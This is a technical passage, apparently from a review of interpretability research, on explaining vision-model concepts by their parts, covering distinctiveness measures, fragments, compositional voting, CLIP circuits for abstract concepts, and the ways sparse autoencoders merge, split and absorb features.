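$$D(m; c, r) = \log_2 \frac{P(m \mid c)}{P(m \mid r)}$$

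The numerator is the motif's coverage, the share of the concept's images that contain it. The denominator is the share of the contrast set that contains it. The logarithm of this fraction gives a score in bits, so each extra bit means the fraction is twice as large.

Here is an invented example:

| Motif | Contrast set | Coverage of cars | Share of contrast set | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
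| Wheels | Trucks | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Low roofline | Trucks | 80% | 10% | 3 bits |
| Wheels | Images without cars or trucks | 95% | 5% | 4.2 bits |
| Badge | Images without cars or trucks | 5% | 0.01% | 9.0 bits |

Wheels distinguish cars well from beaches and kitchens but not at all from trucks. An explanation that lists a concept's distinctive parts is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which other concepts those parts distinguish it from.

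The score also measures how much the motif should change our estimate that an image shows the concept. If a collection has equal numbers of cars and trucks, the odds that an image shows a car are 1 to 1. Seeing a low roofline multiplies those odds by $2^3$, to 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

The badge has the highest score in the table, but 95% of the cars don't have it, so a list of parts sorted by distinctiveness alone would start with one that explains few of the cars. A feature can cover more cars if it responds to any of several parts. Suppose there are twenty makes of car, each with its own badge on 5% of the cars. A feature that responds to any of the badges would cover every car, and if each badge appears in a different 0.01% of the other images, the feature's distinctiveness would still be 9 bits.

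Rare motifs also make the score unreliable. With 10,000 contrast images, a share of 0.01% means a single image, and if that image weren't in the collection, the score would be infinite. *Statistics of high-level scene context*, a study of the objects found in different kinds of scene, meets the same problem: an object that occurs only once in the database is by definition completely diagnostic of its scene. The study therefore uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the object is present reduces uncertainty about the scene:

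$$I(C, F) = H(C) - H(C \mid F)$$

$H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the category, in bits, and $H(C \mid F)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the motif $F$ is present. Mutual information also counts images without the motif, so greater coverage raises it. If half of the images show cars and half show neither cars nor trucks, wheels provide 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, while the badge provides only 0.025, because it is usually absent and we learn almost nothing from its absence. If the other half show trucks instead, wheels provide 0 bits and the low roofline about 0.40.

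### Informative fragments

Research on human and animal vision used mutual information to choose parts of objects long before anyone applied SAEs to vision models. In *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification*, Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002) proposed that the visual system represents objects by features of intermediate complexity that are specific to a class of object, rather than by building blocks, such as wavelets, that apply equally well to any natural image.

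Intermediate features may be useful because they can combine coverage with distinctiveness. A short edge appears in almost every car but also in almost everything else. An image patch that shows a whole car is highly distinctive, but few other cars match it. A patch that shows a headlight and part of the bumper can match many cars and little else.

*Fragment-Based Learning of Visual Object Categories in Non-Human Primates* illustrates how much a part's distinctiveness depends on which classes are being compared. For one experiment, the researchers cut 20 fragments from objects of a class X that were highly informative for telling X from another class, Y. They also cut two sets of 20 control fragments from X that looked comparable but were uninformative for that task. All 60 fragments are parts of X, and the first 20 differ from the rest only in how well they distinguish X from Y.

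When each part is informative on its own, a simple rule can be enough to combine them. *Object Recognition with Informative Features and Linear Classification* (Vidal-Naquet and Ullman, 2003) compared image fragments with wavelets, and a linear rule with a more complex one. It found that when features were chosen for how informative they were individually, a simple linear rule could classify efficiently. Such a rule adds up weighted evidence, as the dog-head detector described earlier does. A later chapter by Ullman and Epshtein, *Visual Classification by a Hierarchy of Extended Fragments*, describes how to build fragments out of smaller ones and reports that the resulting features are significantly more informative. However, scoring parts one at a time misses those that are informative only in combination.

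These fragments were taken from images rather than from inside a trained network, so they show which parts a network could use to recognise a class but not which ones it does use.

### Visual concepts that vote for parts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, ran the network VGG-16 on pictures of six kinds of vehicle and sorted similar activation vectors from one of its later layers into about 200 groups for each kind. They used the centre of each group as a building block and called it a "visual concept", though it is on the scale of a motif, such as part of a wheel. People had separately marked the vehicles' parts, 39 of them for cars.

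The visual concepts didn't correspond one-to-one with the parts. Almost all of them responded to between one and four parts. When a visual concept responded to more than one, it was usually because the parts look alike. One, for example, responded to both side windows and front windows. Most of the rest seemed to respond to common backgrounds, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. Several visual concepts often responded to the same part. For cars, the best visual concept for each part detected it with an average precision of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the best single channel.

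Wang and colleagues then had visual concepts vote for parts. For each pair of a visual concept $v$ and a part $s$, they measured how close the network's activations come to the visual concept near the part, and how close they come elsewhere. Their evidence for the part is the logarithm of a ratio, which can also be written as a difference:

$$E(d) = \log\big(p_{\text{near}}(d) + \varepsilon\big) - \log\big(p_{\text{away}}(d) + \varepsilon\big)$$

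Here $d$ is the distance from the visual concept to the closest activation vector. The likelihood of observing that distance is $p_{\text{near}}(d)$ near the part and $p_{\text{away}}(d)$ where the part is absent. This score measures distinctiveness for a graded match instead of a motif that is either present or absent. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when a match is rare.

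The contrast set here consists of places in vehicle pictures away from the part. A visual concept could therefore score highly by distinguishing a headlight from a door, even if it couldn't distinguish a car's headlight from a motorbike's.

To choose which visual concepts vote for a part, Wang and colleagues favoured those that rarely miss it, so they also selected for coverage. They used 45 for each part. Reducing this to 20 lowered performance by 3%, and reducing it to 10 lowered it by 7.8%. Each vote combines the evidence $E$ with a score for whether the visual concept is in its usual position relative to the part. Negative votes count as zero:

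$$\mathrm{Score}_s(p) = \sum_{v} \max\{0,\ \mathrm{Vote}_{v,s}(p)\}$$

The voting rule is meant for objects that are partly hidden. In the invented example, the absence of wheels is strong evidence against a car, at $\log_2(0.05/0.95) = -4.2$ bits. That evidence is misleading if a bush covers the wheels, but under the voting rule their absence adds nothing. Wang and colleagues tested voting on vehicles with other objects pasted over them. When much of the vehicle was hidden, voting outperformed deep networks trained to detect the parts.

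They designed this voting rule themselves, though. VGG-16 can use negative weights, so a missing wheel may well count as evidence against a car in its later layers.

### When removing a truck makes an image less like a car

Parts that don't distinguish two concepts can still make them similar. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining why a model treats two images as alike. The method uses an SAE to write each image's activation vector as a sum of concept directions. It then removes one concept from one image and measures how much the similarity falls. It does the same for the other image and adds the two results.

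Roberts and colleagues tried this on collages of four small pictures, each from a different one of ten classes. They compared a collage containing a truck with one containing a car but no truck. The other two collage pictures were the same in both. Removing the truck lowered the similarity, although it seemingly should have left it unchanged or even raised it, since the truck was one of the differences. They attribute the drop to lower-level features that trucks and cars share, such as wheels, windows and a chassis.

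The arithmetic is easiest to follow if similarity is the dot product of the two vectors, $a_1^\top a_2$. Removing the truck takes $u_{\text{truck}} v_{\text{truck}}$ out of the first vector, where $u$ is the strength of the concept and $v$ its direction. The second vector contains $u_{\text{car}} v_{\text{car}}$. Between them, these two terms had contributed

$$u_{\text{truck}}\, u_{\text{car}}\; v_{\text{truck}}^\top v_{\text{car}}$$

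If both strengths are 1 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.4, removing the truck lowers the similarity to the car by 0.4. The drop would be zero only if the directions were perpendicular.

Roberts and colleagues describe a single example, and they didn't test whether the wheels caused the fall by removing them. They note that their SAE had only ten entries, one for each class, so it had no separate entry for wheels. A larger dictionary could presumably have one, and the wheels would then appear as something the two collages share. But Roberts and colleagues expect the problem to recur in practice, because it is hard to know how many concepts a dictionary should have.

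A second experiment, on photographs of clothes, used a dictionary of 1,500 concepts. For a pair of striped tops, the method ranked a stripe concept as the most important. The 250 images that activated this concept most all had stripes, so other differences separated them. Short-sleeved tops were in one area, long-sleeved tops were in another, and garments with straps formed their own group.

One of the five most important concepts for the pair of tops seemed to respond to the contrast between a garment and its background. This concept presumably makes nearly all of these photographs similar, so it explains little about why these two tops are more alike than others. Roberts and colleagues suggest correcting for how uniformly a concept occurs across images, which would make their measure closer to a measure of distinctiveness.

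### Abstract concepts and their associated objects

Anger has no physical parts, so a picture of it contains associated things, such as flames or a scowl. Similarly, Han and colleagues traced the "despair" feature to spilled pills and a frown. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models recognise abstract concepts through such objects in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. In metonymy, one thing stands for another from the same situation, as "the crown" can stand for a monarch.

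They chose 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, and collected about 200 icons for each. They used icons because these have little background to confuse the results. GPT-5-nano, a language model, listed words for what the icons show and assigned each word one of four "grounding types", depending on how the icon conveys it. Perceptual words describe colours, shapes and textures. Object words name things one could point to, such as a face. Abstract words name ideas inferred from the picture, such as sadness from a frown, and textual words refer to visible writing. People who checked a sample judged that, on average, 0.68 of the ten words listed for an icon were missing from it, compared with 8.36 when the lists came from other icons.

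Ding and colleagues then trained a transcoder for each layer of CLIP and of DINOv2. When these replaced all of CLIP's MLPs, its accuracy at choosing the right word for an icon fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The weight of a connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times how quickly $t$ changes with it. Starting from the model's score for the correct word, the method passes credit backward along the positive connections:

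$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t} \frac{A_{s \to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s' \to t}}\, \mathrm{MF}(t)$$

$A_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection, and MF stands for MassFlow. The score for "angry" begins with a MassFlow of 1. If a face feature contributes 3 to that score and a fire feature contributes 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25, and each passes its share back in the same way. The diagram leaves out negative connections, so it would not show it if a circuit distinguished anger from excitement by inhibition.

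The method labels a feature by correlating the feature's activation with the presence of each word across icons of the same abstract concept, and keeps only words that fit the icon under study. Like other explanations based on where a feature is active, these labels can name something that merely occurs alongside what the feature detects. For example, if the angry icons that show fire are mostly red, a feature for red could be labelled "fire".

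In CLIP, perceptual features had the largest share of MassFlow in every layer, and the shares of the other three types gradually rose with depth. Most MassFlow was in the early and middle layers, with peaks at layers 0–1 and 4–5. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that the model's important routes form early. However, the method counts the same credit again at each step back, which may explain some of the concentration.

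They also sorted the paths through these circuits into groups. Throughout their length, some paths consisted mainly of perceptual features and others relied on objects. In one path for "merry", the last feature before the answer had the labels "snowflake" and "white". For icons that consisted mostly of the written word, there was a separate kind of path, from perceptual features to textual ones. This kind was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

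The objects on these paths were usually related to the answer in a specific way. Three people who did not know the hypothesis judged each of 300 links between a labelled feature and an abstract word. Of the links on which a majority agreed, 45.6% were metonymic, meaning that the feature was a specific cue within the same event or situation as the word. Another 21.3% were literal, so some abstract concepts reach the model's answer through features that more or less name them. A further 7.7% worked by convention or comparison. Together, these relations accounted for 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired features with the wrong words.

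### Whether the model needs the associated objects

Ding and colleagues tested the circuits by adding random noise to the features on the paths with the most MassFlow. At one noise level, disturbing half of the MassFlow reduced the probability of the correct word by a factor of about seven. The same noise on an equal number of random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. That control may be weak, because about 95% of the features are inactive for any given image.

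In a second test, the circuit's features weren't sufficient by themselves. With everything else ablated, the score for the correct word was close to its level with all features ablated. Restoring the most active 4% of the features outside the circuit brought the score back to 98% of its original value. When the researchers replaced the circuit with a random set of features, the score stayed low no matter how many of the other features they restored, so the circuit as a whole seems to be necessary.

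But these experiments disturb the colours, shapes and objects on a path together, so they don't establish that the fire in an angry icon matters. The noise could have its effect by disturbing the face instead.

### Explanation or correlation

Even if a model does need the fire, it might have learned only that fire and anger tend to occur together. Ding and colleagues tested this idea with the captions from CLIP's training data. For each abstract word $y$, they checked whether the concrete words $w$ with the most MassFlow were also those most strongly associated with $y$ in the captions. Their measure of association, normalised pointwise mutual information, is usually defined as

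$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w, y) = \frac{\log \frac{P(w \mid y)}{P(w)}}{-\log P(w, y)}$$

The numerator is the distinctiveness of $w$ for captions that contain $y$, with all captions as the contrast set. The denominator scales it so that the highest possible value is 1.

MassFlow and NPMI were only very weakly correlated. With 100 concepts and ten images of each, the average correlation was 0.066, and no concept's correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. The average rose only to 0.073 with 20 images per concept and 0.075 with 30. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuits come from the model's internal organisation of visual meaning rather than simply from co-occurrence in the captions.

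This rules out a simple account based on words, but CLIP could still have learned the connection from pictures. It would learn to connect flames with "angry" from a cartoon of a man with flames above his head and the caption "angry boss", even though the word "fire" never appears. Errors in the feature labels would also weaken any correlation. The connection with fire must come from the training data somehow, since CLIP learned about anger only from that data. A more direct test would count how often training images captioned "angry" contain fire.

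Whether the model uses the connection is also a separate question from where the connection came from. The graffiti feature described earlier belongs in an explanation of how that model recognises freight cars, because removing it changed the model's answers. Fire belongs in an explanation of the "angry" response if removing it changes that response. Testing whether the model's concept is really anger is harder, and requires images that show anger and fire separately, such as a furious face without flames and a campfire with nobody near it. A contrast set also helps. If fire appeared in 30% of icons for "angry" and 60% of icons for "hot", it would score −1 bit for anger against heat even if it contributed to both concepts, so the face would have to distinguish anger from heat.

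Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, offer a way to detect when a classifier relies on the wrong cue. They had CLIP and two similar models score images for simple attributes, such as "red wing", and trained a linear classifier to identify bird species and other composite concepts from the scores. To test whether the classifier had learned sensible combinations, they replaced the models' scores with attributes that people had marked. In their hypothetical example, red-winged blackbirds often appear against leaves, so the classifier gives "green" a positive weight. It would do well on the models' scores, because the models confuse the background with the bird, but fail on the human labels, where green isn't one of the bird's colours. In the actual experiments, the models' scores were useful for recognition, but the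 combinations that the classifiers learned from them were hard to interpret.

An associated sign can also mislead a model when someone puts it in the wrong place. Ding and colleagues showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking a product in three sizes and asked it to choose the best deal. It calculated the price per gram and correctly chose the large size, at about $0.70. After they added a "BEST PRICE" badge to the medium size, which cost about $0.80 per gram, the model chose that one without doing the calculation.

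## Whether the motifs found are real units

A list of parts explains a concept only if the model represents those parts separately. Olah and colleagues could start from InceptionV1's neurons and examine the weights between them. In transformers, the list usually comes from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, so it also depends on how that second network was trained.

### Why one entry for a pair is cheaper

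Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for wheels and windows, and a late token contains both with a strength of 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each must activate both, for a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reproduces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the single feature gives a lower loss.

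The model may have no car feature at this layer, only features for wheels and windows, which often occur together. In that case, the SAE would have combined them into one entry. Most people would still call that entry a car feature, because its top images would show cars.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, made this argument with language models in mind. He loosely defines a true feature as a direction that represents roughly one thing, affects the model's output in an understandable way, and can't be divided further. In his example, a model has three features and the SAE has three entries. The first two features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. The SAE may use its entries for the first feature alone, the second alone, and the pair, leaving out the third. This increases the reconstruction error only when the third feature appears, while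 the entry for the pair reduces the sparsity penalty whenever the first two occur together. The reduction outweighs the added error if the third feature is rare enough and the sparsity penalty is heavy enough.

A lighter penalty weakens this incentive, but it also weakens the pressure that separates features. A larger dictionary has room for the third feature, but if wheels and windows occur in varying proportions, the extra entries may represent "mostly wheels" and "mostly windows" instead.

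Till suggested adding a penalty for dictionary directions that are close to each other. One reader tried this on a one-layer language model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active features. This quick test didn't measure whether the features were any closer to the model's own. Till also noted that too heavy a penalty could do harm, because some true features may point in similar directions.

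### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of CLIP's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. A toy model avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the features. In one such experiment, every data point combines one of two features from a first set with one of two from a second, like a shape that is either red or blue and either a circle or a square. A small network compresses four numbers, one for each feature, into two and learns to recover the original four. It stores red and blue as opposite directions on one axis, and circle and square as opposite directions on a perpendicular axis.

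SAEs trained on the two-number activations mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for pairs such as "red circle". When the two features in a data point always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the four original features. When the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Some runs with a light penalty and a high learning rate found single features, but other runs reached a lower loss with pairs.

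The second result is surprising at first, because a strong red with a weak circle isn't on a diagonal. Let $a$ be the strength of red and $b$ the smaller strength of circle. Separate entries cost $a + b$. With diagonal entries, the SAE can add a little "red square" to "red circle", so that the square partly cancels the circle. The cost is

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,a$$

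Averaged over all strengths, this is about 0.94, compared with 1 for separate entries. The saving is small, but it favours the pairs.

When red appears alone, the separate entry instead has the lower sparsity penalty, at $a$ compared with $\sqrt{2}\,a$ for the diagonals. If only these four entries are available and the features' strengths are independent, separate features have the lower average penalty once about 22% of the data points contain a single feature. SAEs should therefore be most likely to merge parts that rarely appear apart. For example, they should be more likely to merge an eye with the rest of a face than a wheel with car windows, since wheels often appear without windows, as on bicycles.

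Readers of the experiment objected that the SAEs hadn't failed. An SAE is trained only on activations, which don't show which axes the experimenter had in mind. Someone could have generated the same data with "red circle" as a basic feature. One reader attributed the result to the data's principal directions, which he took to be the diagonals. Both datasets have equal variance in every direction, so they have no principal directions in the statistical sense. But in the first dataset every point lies on a diagonal, and in the second the points fill a square whose corners are on the diagonals. The experimenter accepted that the features in the first dataset weren't the ones he had intended.

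This objection weakens the claim that SAEs miss the true units, but it worsens the problem for explanation by parts. If activations alone don't determine the units, we have to look at how later layers use those activations. For example, if a later layer responds to wheels in the same way on bicycles and cars, that is a reason to treat wheels as a unit, whether or not the SAE's dictionary contains one for them.

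### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs recovered a model's units, a larger dictionary should contain the units of a smaller one and add rarer ones. Till describes a different pattern in SAEs that Anthropic trained on a language model. A dictionary of 512 entries had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary of 16,384 entries had one for "the" in mathematics, especially complex analysis, and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic's researchers suggested that larger dictionaries come closer to the model's true features, which are finer still. Till argues that the model more likely has separate features for "the" and for each topic, and that a larger SAE has room for more combinations of them.

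Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a single correct list of units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also with language models. They call units canonical if they form a unique and complete list and can't be divided. First, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete, while others could only replace features it already had. Next, they trained one SAE to decompose another's decoder directions. It split a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

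The Einstein feature is therefore not the smallest possible unit. But the second SAE has the same bias towards frequent combinations as the first, so "scientist" isn't necessarily a unit of the model either.

These findings come from text. Vision SAEs are trained with much the same loss, so training favors splitting and merging features for the same reasons, but how often this happens in vision is a separate question. If it does happen, two researchers with dictionaries of different sizes could draw different diagrams of the same car concept in the same model. One diagram might have a node for wheels, and the other might have nodes for spoked wheels and wheels seen at an angle.

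### One object divided among many features

An object in an image usually covers many neighbouring patches. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) observe that SAEs often divide an object among several features and leave holes in the activation map of the feature that is supposed to cover it. They trace this partly to the SAE loss, which is a sum of separate losses, one for each patch, and so doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged. If we shuffle the patch vectors after the vision model has produced them, each one activates the same features as before and the total loss is unchanged. The standard SAEs in the study were trained on shuffled patches.

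For example, a car might cover six patches in a row. One feature could cover all six, two features could cover three each, or two features could alternate. The loss is the same in all three cases if every patch has one active feature of strength 1 and the reconstructions are equally good. This explains why nothing in training prevents fragmentation, but not why training would favour it. Mencattini and colleagues suggest that it might because of a trade-off they had studied earlier, in which the dictionary that reconstructs best with a fixed number of active features may have features that mix several concepts.

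Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of each patch $i$, meaning its list of feature activations, into a smooth part $s_i$, for content it shares with its neighbours, and a local part $r_i$, for details such as edges and small objects. It adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left[\sum_{\{i,j\}} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \sum_{\{i,j\}} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_2^2\right]$$

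The sums over $\{i,j\}$ run over neighbouring patches, $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\kappa$ is a constant large enough to keep the total nonnegative. The first term is large when neighbours have different smooth codes. For the six car patches, it is 0 with a single feature, 2 with two features covering three patches each, and 10 with alternating features. The other two terms favour contrast between neighbours in the local code. To encourage the split, the encoder estimates a patch's smooth code only from its neighbours. A second encoder then encodes what is left over.

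The team first tested this on synthetic activations with known concepts, using 300 matched comparisons for each of four types of SAE. They report that Spatial-SAE recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, which appears to be the average win rate of 96% across the four types. It won every comparison with two of the types, and its lowest win rate was about 85%.

That comparison was uneven because Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the synthetic data separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. In a further test, a model that received the separate parts but had no spatial penalty beat the standard SAE in 98 to 99% of configurations. The fairer comparison is between two models that both receive the separate parts, one with the penalty and one without. At its lightest setting, the penalty improved F1 in 91% of configurations, and the gain in the main sweep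 was at most 6.9 percentage points.

Spatial-SAE had to learn the two parts from real DINOv2 activations. Mencattini and colleagues used photographs in which people had labelled every pixel. For each class, they took the feature whose active patches best matched the labelled region, then divided its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained to find the class. The table gives this normalised F1 and the share of variance each SAE reconstructs, both in percent, with about 16 active features per patch.

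| Type of SAE | F1, standard | F1, spatial | Variance, standard | Variance, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 41.4 |

Spatial-SAE's features match objects better than a standard SAE's, but its reconstruction is clearly worse. Its TopK version needs 64 active features per patch to capture 61.1% of the variance, while the standard SAE captures the same share with 8. At that level of variance, Spatial-SAE's F1 is only 3 points higher (61.0 against 58.0).

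The loss in reconstruction is concentrated in fine spatial detail, where Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts aren't found. That may be true of their labelled classes, such as walls, sky and people, but a motif can be much smaller. In a 224-pixel photograph, a dog's eye may cover a single 14-pixel patch. The TopK version also reserves only 2 of its 16 active features for local detail. It could therefore improve the features for whole objects while making those for smaller parts worse, but the study didn't test this.

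Smooth maps aren't necessarily more faithful to the model, either. If DINOv2 represents a car's bonnet and wheels differently, a feature whose map has holes may describe the model accurately. The human masks can't show whether it does, because they mark where people see an object.

### Hierarchies and absorption

Merging and splitting matter more because of feature absorption, which prevents the resulting features from forming an orderly hierarchy where "dog" is active whenever "corgi" is. Suppose a corgi's activation vector contains a general dog direction and a perpendicular corgi direction, each with strength 1. Using a separate entry for each direction gives a sparsity penalty of 2, but using a single corgi entry that also includes the dog direction gives only 1.41. The dog feature then stays off for corgis, so it represents "dog, except a corgi". David Chanin and colleagues described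 this failure in language models in 2024.

If a car feature absorbed a wheel feature in the same way, the wheel feature would be inactive on cars. A circuit diagram would then leave wheels out of the car concept, even though the car feature would still contain the information about wheels.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for absorption in vision SAEs as part of a wider test. They set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general "parent" features and more specific "child" features:

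| Requirement | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature represents something people can recognise |
| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble each other |
| Activation implication | The parent is active whenever the child is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong |
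| Frequent refinement | An active parent often has an active child |
| Conditional correlation | The parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child |

All the metrics work without human labels. For example, one scores a feature as more specific if the images that activate it have more similar embeddings. On ImageNet's known class hierarchy, this metric scored the child class as more specific than its parent in 94% of cases.

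They trained six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal model Gemma 4. Most of these SAEs don't come with a hierarchy, so the team built one from 500,000 images for CLIP and DINOv2. They drew a link from a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. The table shows the results for CLIP, where each SAE had about 6,140 features.

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
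|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

The sixth type, MP-SAE, gave an empty graph. Most of the others had essentially two levels, but the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had more. This SAE learns to reconstruct each vector several times with different numbers of active features. In one of its hierarchies, "birds" leads to "chickens", which leads to roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also appear under "birds", probably because of their wings.

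H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy, with 16 children for every parent. Parents and children were active together as intended, but many of the children didn't represent anything coherent.

Requiring 90% overlap removes most cases of ordinary ("hard") absorption from the graph, since an absorbed parent is inactive when its child is active. A "soft" form remained, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. For example, a dog feature might have a value of 1.0 for an indistinct dog and 0.4 for an obvious corgi. Every type of SAE with a graph had a substantial number of parents whose activation fell as their children's rose. Ranking images by such a parent's activation would place the clearest examples of its children low on the list.

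These hierarchies test part-whole structure only indirectly. Grandien and colleagues include links for kinds (tennis is a sport) and for aspects (a racket is an aspect of tennis). Their rule for links can also turn a part into a parent. If 95% of car images contain wheels, "wheel" is active for nearly all of the car feature's activation, so the rule makes "wheel" the parent of "car". This link looks the same as one from "vehicle" to "car". For CLIP and DINOv2, they also used a single vector for each image, so the features describe whole images rather than patches. A test of parts would need links based on which features contribute to which others, as in a circuit.

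### Checking features against human labels

Another approach is to check whether an SAE's features match things that people have already named. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs with labelled attributes, such as a spotted breast, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four types of SAE on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

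For each label, their method picks the feature that best matches the images with that label. It then sets aside the images this feature covers and picks another feature for the rest, stopping when the match no longer improves or after three features. With CLIP, small groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features. This is evidence from vision that one human concept is often spread over several SAE features.

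The method joins the features in a group with OR, so it can recognise a concept that the SAE has split into cases, but it isn't suited to a concept composed of parts. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly. Detecting a striped belly would require AND, because OR would also match a plain belly or a striped wing.

A match on photographs may also come from things that merely occur together, so the team made pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene, and people checked the results. The score for a set of edits is

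$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose an edit replaces a plain breast with a spotted one. If a "spotted" feature switches on in 50% of the pairs, a "plain" feature switches off in 30%, and neither changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

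Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For object removal, the response also fell in the largest dictionaries of three of the four types, although for JumpReLU SAEs it fell only slightly, and only at 4,096 features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. The response might decline because larger dictionaries split a concept into more features. If a dictionary has ten features for different kinds of spotted breast, an edit may activate one that isn't among the three matched to the label.

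The study also casts doubt on some common measures of interpretability. One is the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. Grandien and colleagues relied on it to judge how specific a feature is. Klotz and colleagues found that its average hardly differed between trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random activations. Their own two scores were clearly lower for untrained SAEs and random activations than for trained SAEs.

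Agreement with human labels doesn't establish whether a feature is a unit of the model. A model might recognise birds by a combination of colour and outline that nobody has named, and a feature for that combination would match no label. The edits show that a feature responds to a change in the image, but not that later layers use it.

### Units with several dimensions

All these problems concern which directions to choose. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, question whether a unit should be a single direction. Trees, for example, vary in height, foliage and species. If the model represents them as a region with several dimensions of variation, an SAE has to cover that region with many single directions. On this view, that is partly why splitting occurs.

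A method developed at the interpretability company Goodfire groups dictionary entries into blocks of, for example, 16. In its simplest version, the encoder computes every entry's activation, keeps the few blocks with the longest activation vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Entries within an active block can take any value, including negative ones. Each block is a single feature, and an image's position within the block describes which variety of the concept is present.

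In DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, one block responds to arches. A patch's position in the block's space shifts smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top. Another block covers hands holding an object, from the wrist to the fingertips. If the model represents arches this way, the foot and the top are positions within one unit, and a diagram with a separate node for each would split that unit.

Across 32,000 blocks, most concepts seemed to have two to four dimensions. The measure was stable rank, usually defined as

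$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the amount of variation along the block's $i$-th main direction. If the amounts are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. Blocks could have used all 16 dimensions but rarely had a stable rank above 4.

Fel and colleagues also re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the best-tested motifs in the circuits literature. Each neuron responds to curves at certain angles, and SAE features divide the angles in a similar way. A single block represented the angle continuously. Some of its components repeated once per full rotation of the curve and others twice or more, which would explain why some curve neurons respond again when the curve is rotated by 180 degrees. Olah and colleagues may still be right about how small curves combine into larger ones, but the individual detectors would be samples from a continuous range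 instead of separate parts.

The team reports that blocks describe activations more faithfully and compactly than an SAE. Blocks also worked for steering an image generator. Moving through the block for pretzels produced pretzels with different twists. This is better evidence of a real unit than reconstruction alone, because the generator's images change systematically.

But a block can combine separate motifs that usually occur together, just as a single entry can. The limit applies to the number of active blocks, so if wheels and windows usually occur together, putting them in one block uses less of the limit than putting them in two. Such a block would have several dimensions, and its images would vary smoothly from one part of a car to another. The arch and hand blocks could have arisen this way. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the model's later layers use each block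 as a whole or use its dimensions separately.

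## What the parts leave out: arrangement, interaction and whole-image properties

Suppose a model has separate units for wheels, windows and a low roofline, and these units feed its car concept. A list of these parts and how much each contributes would fully explain the concept's response to a whole car if that response were the sum of the contributions. The list is incomplete if the response also depends on how the parts are arranged, whether they appear together, or a property of the whole image that no part carries.

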